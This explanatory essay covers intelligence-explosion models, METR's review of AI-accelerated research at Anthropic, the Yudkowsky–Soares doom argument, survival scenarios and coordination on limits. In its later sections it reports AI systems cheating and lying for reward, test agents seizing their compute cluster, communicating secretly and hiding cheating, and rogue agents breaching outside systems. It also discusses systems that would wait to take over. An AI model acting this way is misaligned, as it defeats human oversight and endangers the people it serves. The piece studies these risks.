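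One estimate puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. Some earlier writers expected a much faster process. Yudkowsky argued in 2013, using evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, that an intelligence explosion might take anywhere from seconds to years.

### Whether chips would hold research back

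AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which require chips. If a laboratory has enough chips for only ten large experiments a year, a million AI researchers can choose those ten more carefully but can't run more.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research output, because the fixed supply of chips limits it. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output about thirtyfold.

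In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period, while researchers' wages rose. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should respond by using much more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured the strength of this response in two ways.

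The baseline version uses the total computing power available for research and gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace chips. A software intelligence explosion is then possible if research returns are high enough.

The alternative version uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. As models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power, so cheaper chips don't let the company run more of them. This version gave an estimate of σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour can't replace experiments at all. If σ is zero, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

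So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on which experiments matter. In the alternative version, better software does not remove the bottleneck, because although a given experiment takes less compute, the largest model becomes more powerful by the same proportion, and researchers need a correspondingly larger experiment to learn about it.

Neither estimate is strong. The alternative one depends on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year, and they warn that it could be badly wrong. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing power, the baseline estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the value of 1 that separates the two cases.

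Much depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, which they can already do to some extent. If AI researchers got steadily better at this, they could run more useful experiments on each chip, and labour would in effect replace computing power. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on whether computing power is a bottleneck mixed and call for more data.

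Even with plenty of chips, a large training run can take three months or more, and a team can't learn from its results until it ends. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* covers the related problem that many research steps have to happen in order, which could delay an explosion even after full automation.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The models so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible and instead divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done.

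AI can improve in two ways. It can become more capable, which means it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, which means it does more work on those tasks with the same computing power. If an AI system starts to write better code with the same computing power, this counts as a gain in efficiency because the system could already write code.

A software intelligence explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If AI can do only half of the research tasks, people must do the rest, and they become the bottleneck however efficient AI becomes. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another (σ = 0.61), research output could then never exceed about six times what people produce alone. Progress in capability raises this limit, to about 370 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks.

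Suppose that AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient. The same chips have to cover more kinds of work, so total AI labour stays the same, and only gains in efficiency would add to the population of AI researchers. If the chips supply nine times as much labour as the human staff, output can never exceed ten times what people produce alone, even when AI can do everything.

Tadepalli writes the conditions as two returns, both of which must be above 1:

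efficiency returns = g_E / g_R,

capability returns = g_C / ((1 − σ)·g_R).

Here the historical rates are g_E, the growth rate of efficiency; g_C, the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do; and g_R, the growth rate of research labour. The smaller of the two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates. In this model, AI never does every task, but progress can still accelerate without limit if the human share shrinks fast enough.

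He combined four measures of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen, and estimated that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace.

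No one has a list of all AI research tasks, so measuring capability takes more steps. Tadepalli used the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

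Both central estimates are above 1, but both intervals extend below it. To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the six inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. He stresses that the 49% is a share of simulations run with those ranges, not the probability of an explosion.

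He has more confidence in another result. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes efficiency growth the most valuable input to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

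Existing measurements of efficiency differ by a factor of more than ten. One, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, would by itself give efficiency returns of about 1.4. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.1. The price-based measure is closest to the quantity the model uses, but it comes from a small set of freely available AI systems over about a year and a half. AI companies could provide much better data on their own leading systems, including how efficiency changes when they do more research.

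The capability estimate is also less certain than its distance above 1 suggests. Tadepalli based the 60% figure on 15 test tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. Even with the lowest value he considered for that figure, the capability returns would be about 1.4, still above the threshold. But METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, are tidier than most real research. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon has grown faster since 2024. This would strengthen the case for the capability condition, which is already the more likely one to hold, but would not affect the efficiency condition.

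Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. If experiments are a serious constraint, this makes an explosion look too likely. The model also leaves out AI that chooses research directions much better than any person. Such AI could make an explosion more likely.

### A singularity in research taste

That kind of judgement, which AI researchers call research taste, is central to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, a group led by Kokotajlo. The model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI systems first take over a company's coding, then match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improve themselves without human help.

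Better coding helps less over time because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, but better research taste can still help. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, an online discussion of the idea, describes taste in terms of how much experimentation a researcher needs to make a given amount of progress. A researcher with enough taste could learn what they needed from experiments others had already done.

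A taste-only singularity occurs if improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the last. In the model, this happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If AI's taste becomes 1.6 times as good with each doubling, each takes about 94% as long as the last. If taste becomes only 1.3 times as good, each takes about 15% longer. This is the same kind of threshold as r = 1, but for the quality of research instead of the number of researchers.

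It offers a way around a shortage of chips, but nobody knows whether the condition holds. There is some evidence that AI systems have research taste. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems predicted which ideas would work more accurately than human experts did. It is much harder to measure how fast taste improves as AI systems get better. AI Futures Project says that many of its model's inputs are intuitive guesses, and Kokotajlo trusted the model's estimate of the speed of an explosion less than its date for full coding automation. The model's simulations range from superintelligence within months to an explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips.

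### How much AI research AI does now

AI systems already do a large part of the work at AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Inc. Russia reported on a letter that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sent to the prime minister on 30 November. According to the letter, each OpenAI researcher now oversees AI agents that do nearly six working days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The letter also states that Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

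When AI does more of the work, progress does not speed up in proportion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this makes a researcher more than twice as productive if the extra code is as good as the old, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Mid-2026 estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, collected by AI Futures Project, ranged from a factor of 1.04 (which Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound) to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Such surveys are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier one for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to these questions.

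A more direct approach is to measure how fast AI systems improve. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and published their report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

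The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR thinks the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

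Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the report harder to verify. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) replied that the report "is missing too much". The sceptic has a point about the causes. The benchmark scores are fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

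Anthropic has set its own threshold, at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already passed this threshold.

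Even if Anthropic's line has been crossed, that would not show that AI progress now accelerates by itself. The line concerns the speed of progress, whereas r > 1 means that the speed keeps rising even when the numbers of people and chips stay the same. A company that doubles its pace with AI tools and then stays at the new pace has crossed the line without reaching r > 1. Acceleration can also come from a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. To find out whether the process sustains itself, researchers would need to know how much of the progress would have continued with staff and chips held constant, and no company has published that.

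Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that those from newer systems were probably approaching it. They relied on a July analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham and others. METR's later findings fit this judgement, since people still direct the research at Anthropic but AI contributes more each month. Some forecasters go further, and Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

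It may be hard to notice when AI progress crosses the threshold. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on automating AI research, argues that this automation is unlikely to happen in one recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view. In the simple model where human and AI effort add up, the pace of progress changes smoothly as AI's share passes 1/r.

### Slowing a process that accelerates by itself

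These models support the existence of a mathematical threshold in the growth of AI capability, but its location is very uncertain. They describe only how fast AI software improves, so a claim that the resulting systems would be fatal to humanity needs separate arguments.

People could still stop a self-sustaining acceleration. The models assume that companies keep their chips running on AI research. In the example with r = 1.5, halving the number of chips would halve the workforce, and the series of doublings would take 58 months instead of 29. Switching off all the chips would stop the acceleration, much as Fermi's team stopped their reactor, but the improved software would still exist for anyone who turned the chips back on.

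A limit on efficiency could prevent the acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, keeping efficiency returns at or below 1 rules out an explosion however fast capability improves. On his central estimate, those returns would have to fall by only about 6%. The reduction needed depends on the most uncertain measurement, however, and regulators might find it harder to detect a more efficient algorithm than to count chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres and to limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except one it favours.

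The greatest difficulty for governments would be lack of time. With r = 1.5, the first three doublings of software efficiency take about 14.5 months, and all the remaining doublings, up to the physical limits, would happen within another 14.5 months. If a government waited for clear evidence of acceleration and then took more than a year to agree on a response, most of the change could already have happened. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare these measures in advance.

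## Whether building superintelligence would make catastrophe certain

A forecast of how fast AI will improve does not predict what a superintelligent system would do. The best-known argument that it would kill everyone is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, and Soares is its president.

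Their claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence using something like today's methods and understanding. It might not hold if the science of AI were much better. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), a shorter statement of MIRI's view that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, attaches the same conditions.

### The argument and its four premises

The argument starts with training, which adjusts billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its outputs score well. Engineers don't write the system's goals by hand, and many different goals could lead to the same high scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food. Humans inherited a taste for sweetness and later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a system that scores well for being helpful might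 pursue something that only coincided with helpfulness during training, such as approval. Once it had new options, it could pursue that goal in ways that weren't helpful.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it reliably steers events towards some outcome and finds another route when something blocks its first one. It need not have feelings or be conscious.

Critics think the comparison with evolution proves too little. Unlike evolution, developers choose the training data, test the system in thousands of situations and can partly look inside it. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several critiques, including a review by the philosopher William MacAskill, who objects that imperfect alignment is not the same as catastrophic misalignment. A system could have somewhat wrong goals and still care whether people survive. The analogy makes it plausible that training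 will produce unintended goals, but it can't show how far they would be from the intended ones.

The next premise, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that only wanted to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers and energy, and couldn't prove any if somebody switched it off. Even without any hostility towards people, it would have reason to take resources they need and to stop them from interfering. A system with open-ended goals would therefore have a reason to seek power, but other goals might outweigh that reason. A system that cared strongly about obeying the law, or that could fully achieve its goal with one computer, might gain little from a takeover.

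Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that a superintelligence would win any conflict. Bensinger and colleagues point out that computers rarely stay at the human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mother Jones, expects that systems emerging from an intelligence explosion could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Go is an easier case than war, because a program can play millions of practice games on a perfect copy of the board. An AI could not practice taking over the world in that way, and it would at first depend on people for electricity and chips. Still, a superintelligence would by definition be better than the best human generals, hackers and engineers, so it would be rash to count on defeating one.

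The last premise is that alignment must work on the first critical attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but researchers can safely test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over. The method then has to work on the first system strong enough to do so, because a failure there would leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch.

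If a method has worked on 300 weaker systems without a failure, that is good evidence that it fails less than 1% of the time on systems of that kind. It is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a system that, unlike those 300, could get away with disobedience.

A Lawfare review of the book argues that the outcome depends partly on what happens before the first superhuman system exists, a question Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle. If capability rises gradually, some system may try to take over when it has only a 10% chance of success. Nine times out of ten, people would survive and learn from the attempt. But a patient system would wait until it was likely to win, so the failed attempts would come from reckless systems, and the lessons might not apply to patient ones.

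Only the premise about winning a conflict is purely about capability. The premises about goals and power concern alignment, and the first-attempt premise concerns what researchers can learn about alignment in time. Fast progress does not establish any of these three premises. If a system became a million times more capable overnight and still reliably did what people intended, it would not set out to kill anyone. Speed matters indirectly, because it leaves researchers less time and widens the capability gap between the last system they tested and the first dangerous one.

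Near-certainty also requires great confidence in every premise. For a 99% chance that all four hold, each would need a chance of about 99.7% given the ones before it. The total risk could be higher than the chance that all four hold, because superintelligence might cause a catastrophe even if one premise is false, for example if a dictator used an obedient system to seize the world.

### Four ways to survive

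In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They define destruction to include extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems holding political power would not count as destruction if people kept a good deal of personal freedom. They identify four main ways humanity could survive and a serious difficulty with each.

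In a technical plateau, researchers never find a way to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity. Many talented people with billions of dollars in funding are working to avoid such a plateau, and AI has kept improving. To prevent catastrophe, the plateau might also have to come below superintelligence, because millions of systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous too if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

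In a cultural plateau, people ban the research needed to build superintelligence. They would have to agree on the danger, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. A ban would become harder to achieve as AI became more embedded in the economy.

Powerful AI systems that are aligned have no reason to destroy humanity. They do not need perfect morals, since a system that ignored people and studied mathematics would meet this standard. But such a system would still compete with people for resources. Companies would also have little use for AI that ignored them, so they would keep building systems that did not ignore people.

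The remaining possibility is oversight, where some systems have dangerous goals but people detect and disable them every time. This is hard to sustain, because a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years would require an average risk of about one in 28,000 a year, and people and off switches are rarely so reliable. Each new generation of AI might also get past protections that worked on the last. AI could help improve those protections, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when the dangers grow faster than the defences.

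To calculate the probability of destruction, they multiply the chances that each of the four ways to survive fails, given that the previous ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. The pessimistic estimate of destruction is 6,561 times the optimistic one, although the chances of success behind them differ only by a factor of nine.

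The same method gives the following results for two other sets of inputs, one fairly optimistic and one pessimistic. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Chance of success, if those above have failed | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 2% |
| Cultural plateau | 40% | 10% |
| Alignment | 70% | 10% |
| Oversight | 60% | 10% |
| **Chance that AI destroys humanity** | **6%** | **71%** |
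| **The same, if extremely powerful AI exists** | **12%** | **81%** |

The bottom row is the right comparison for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim because it leaves out the plateaus. Even the pessimist, who gives alignment and oversight only a one in ten chance each, is well short of certainty. To reach 99%, the pessimist would have to give each a chance of about half a percent. The difficulties that Cappelen and colleagues describe are good reasons to doubt that any one of the four will succeed, but they don't justify probabilities that low.

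Cappelen and colleagues argue that even optimists should put the risk at 5% or more. For example, if there is at most an 80% chance that either plateau occurs, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will be built. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work.

These calculations are easy to get wrong when one cause can defeat several protections. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, alignment and oversight each fail 90% of the time, perhaps because the systems are good at deceiving people. If it is easy, each fails 10% of the time. Overall, each fails half the time. Multiplying those figures gives a 25% chance that both fail, but the true chance is 41%. Cappelen and colleagues avoid this error in principle by asking how likely each protection is to work once the others have failed,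 although people find such questions hard to answer.

The list may also be incomplete. Rival AI systems might restrain one another, or people might settle somewhere that AI has no interest in. If possibilities like these had a 20% chance of saving humanity after everything else had failed, the pessimist's 71% would fall to 57%.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that humanity will suddenly face a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to reorganise their work around the new tools. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes can kill people.

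Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. In their view, people decide how much power an AI system gets. People can restrict its permissions, audit it, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other software and machinery, and these measures can work even if the system is badly aligned. If this is right, oversight is much more promising than Cappelen and colleagues suggest, and the premise that a superintelligence would win every conflict is doubtful.

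The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI companies don't have to wait for hospitals or governments to adopt AI before using it in their own research. The project has turned out to be right about this, since AI now writes most of Anthropic's code. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow a software intelligence explosion inside one company.

Events in 2026 have also weakened the idea that people decide how much power an AI system gets. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia, gaining access that nobody had chosen to give them.

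A defender of the normal-technology view can answer that poor security caused these breaches and that better security would prevent them. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing sceptics of technological apocalypse, makes this case, arguing that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit and that the remedies are closer at hand. This is a fair reply about the breaches so far, but experience with weaker systems can't show whether ordinary security would hold against a system much better at hacking than any person.

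The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong general AI in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. Much of the remaining dispute is therefore about whether such systems will come soon, and the evidence as of late 2026 favours those who said they might. That evidence is about capability, so it neither supports nor weakens the premises about alignment.

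### What present-day models can show

Some behaviour of real AI systems is relevant to alignment. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method of training AI with human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is a small version of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, since the developers wanted honest work and got work that merely scores well.

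Christiano's main example is an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running the test. He thinks an attempted AI takeover would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also treat people as obstacles to overcome and seek full control.

The sceptics in the Breakthrough Journal accept that the agents communicated secretly, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating, but see little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Volition matters less than it seems to, because the argument for catastrophe needs only systems that steer effectively towards the wrong outcome. A stronger objection is that although the incident shows that training can produce harmful and deceptive behaviour, it doesn't show that more capable systems will seek control of the world.

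More encouragingly, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025), though he remained very worried about future ones. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%.

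AI systems that behave well on nearly every task might still cause a catastrophe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks it about 90% likely that today's systems try to do what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks it about 80% likely that early superintelligences will too, but he believes the rare exceptions would still leave a risk above 10%. If AI systems carried out a billion tasks a day and one in a million went badly wrong, there would be a thousand failures a day. In the discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed and thought that most of the danger comes from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals. Unrelated failures are much easier to survive than the same number of systems working towards one goal.

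The most systematic evidence comes from reviews of AI companies' own safety claims. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment affecting all their behaviour. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company had rated this risk very low in February.

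In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

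This finding is weak evidence about what superintelligence would do. Suppose Anthropic's training methods produce either systems that would seize power if they could or systems that never would. A model too weak to seize power would cause no catastrophe in either case, so its harmlessness barely favours either possibility and doesn't show that stronger models will be safe. The review doesn't support the claim that catastrophe is certain either. Jurkovic and colleagues found the case against misalignment inadequate, but they did not find that the models had lethal goals.

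Safety that depends on limited capabilities also lasts only as long as those limits do. Anthropic acknowledges, as one weakness of its analysis, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

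More useful evidence would come from systems that could do serious damage and believed nobody was watching, or from methods that let researchers read a system's goals directly. Testing such systems becomes more dangerous as the tests become more informative. Until researchers can read goals reliably, people will have to judge the risk without measuring it directly. Christiano says that any number is a subjective opinion. His own is that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about even. He hopes the real figure will be much lower, because it depends on what people do.

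### Whether anyone has to build it

Even if superintelligence would certainly be fatal, catastrophe would be inevitable only if somebody was bound to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the common fatalism that if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. They call for an immediate halt, and MIRI has published a draft treaty alongside the book. *The Problem* says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

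Competition pushes developers forward, but it has not made restraint impossible. In a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends staying at the front of the field by arguing that a company can do far more to raise the whole industry's standards if it is among the leaders. Every company can reason this way, and if they all do, the race continues. Anthropic has also dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, which Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. But he says that Anthropic held back its Mythos models from general release between February and June to allow time for security work, and probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so.

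A simple game shows when rivals would prefer to stop. Two countries must each decide whether to build superintelligence. A country that builds it alone gains 10 points, and its rival loses 10. If both build it, neither gains an advantage. If either country builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points.

When p, the risk of catastrophe, is below 10%, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. When p is above 10%, a country does better by holding back if its confidence that the other will also hold back is greater than 10% divided by p. At a 12% risk, it needs to be more than about 83% sure, and at a 50% risk, more than 20% sure.

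The more certain catastrophe would be, the weaker the reason to race. But this deters leaders only if they believe in the danger. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% will build even if the real figure is 90%. The game also has only two players. With dozens of companies, the least worried one might decide the outcome for everyone.

Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident could persuade doubters. The *Hindenburg* fire ended the age of passenger airships, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island contributed to a long slump in the building of American nuclear power stations, though construction never stopped completely and two new reactors started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, yet no country has given up cars or industry. An accident seems more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused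 it and no easy fix would prevent another. According to the Harvard Gazette, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have tried to prepare for such a moment by analysing a major AI-enabled terrorist attack before one happens. They hope to prevent it or, failing that, to help governments respond better. They conclude that it is not too late, and that the outcome depends largely on what companies and governments choose now.

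Societies have sometimes restrained a technology without first suffering a disaster. Taboos and laws have kept human cloning from becoming established, and most countries have agreed to give up chemical weapons. These precedents are encouraging but imperfect. Human cloning gives a country no advantage over its rivals, and treaties can be broken. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme anyway. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in the advantage they give a state, but nine countries have them, so restraint has been only partial. If a single superintelligence would be fatal, stopping all but nine countries from building one would not prevent catastrophe.

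Enforcement might be easier for AI than for biological weapons, because training a leading model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce and hard to make. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of even small collections of these chips. But if training efficiency keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the same training would need only about a hundredth of the chips after five years. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban research into more efficient methods.

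A ban could be worthwhile even if it lasted a few decades rather than thousands of years. In the pessimistic calculation above, alignment has a 10% chance of success and the risk from extremely powerful AI is 81%. If researchers used those decades to raise the chance of success to 50%, the risk would fall to 45%.

In late 2026, AI companies began seriously discussing limits on AI. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, and the first test would be whether people can monitor the system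 reliably. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and asked other companies to make the same commitment.

They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. The idea builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a dangerous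 system.

The proposal differs from what Yudkowsky and Soares want, since Altman and Brockman intend to keep building more capable AI as safeguards improve. It binds nobody yet. Companies could agree to it among themselves, but they would need governments to stop a competitor that refused. Stopping a Chinese competitor of American companies, or the reverse, would need an agreement between the United States and China.

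Those two governments have begun talks. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to remain under human control. Neither account describes a limit that either side could verify. In the game above, each country would still have to decide how far to trust the other, and inspections would do more to raise that trust than shared statements of concern.

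## Risk that builds up without a single decisive moment

Kasirzadeh thinks AI systems less powerful than superintelligence could together cause an existential catastrophe through harms that nobody would call existential on their own, such as propaganda, surveillance and lost jobs. If she is right, a treaty that kept everyone from building superintelligence would not remove every existential risk from AI.

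### Many small harms and a trigger

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, unlike the usual decisive one, most of the damage occurs before the final event. Small disruptions wear down society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before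 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

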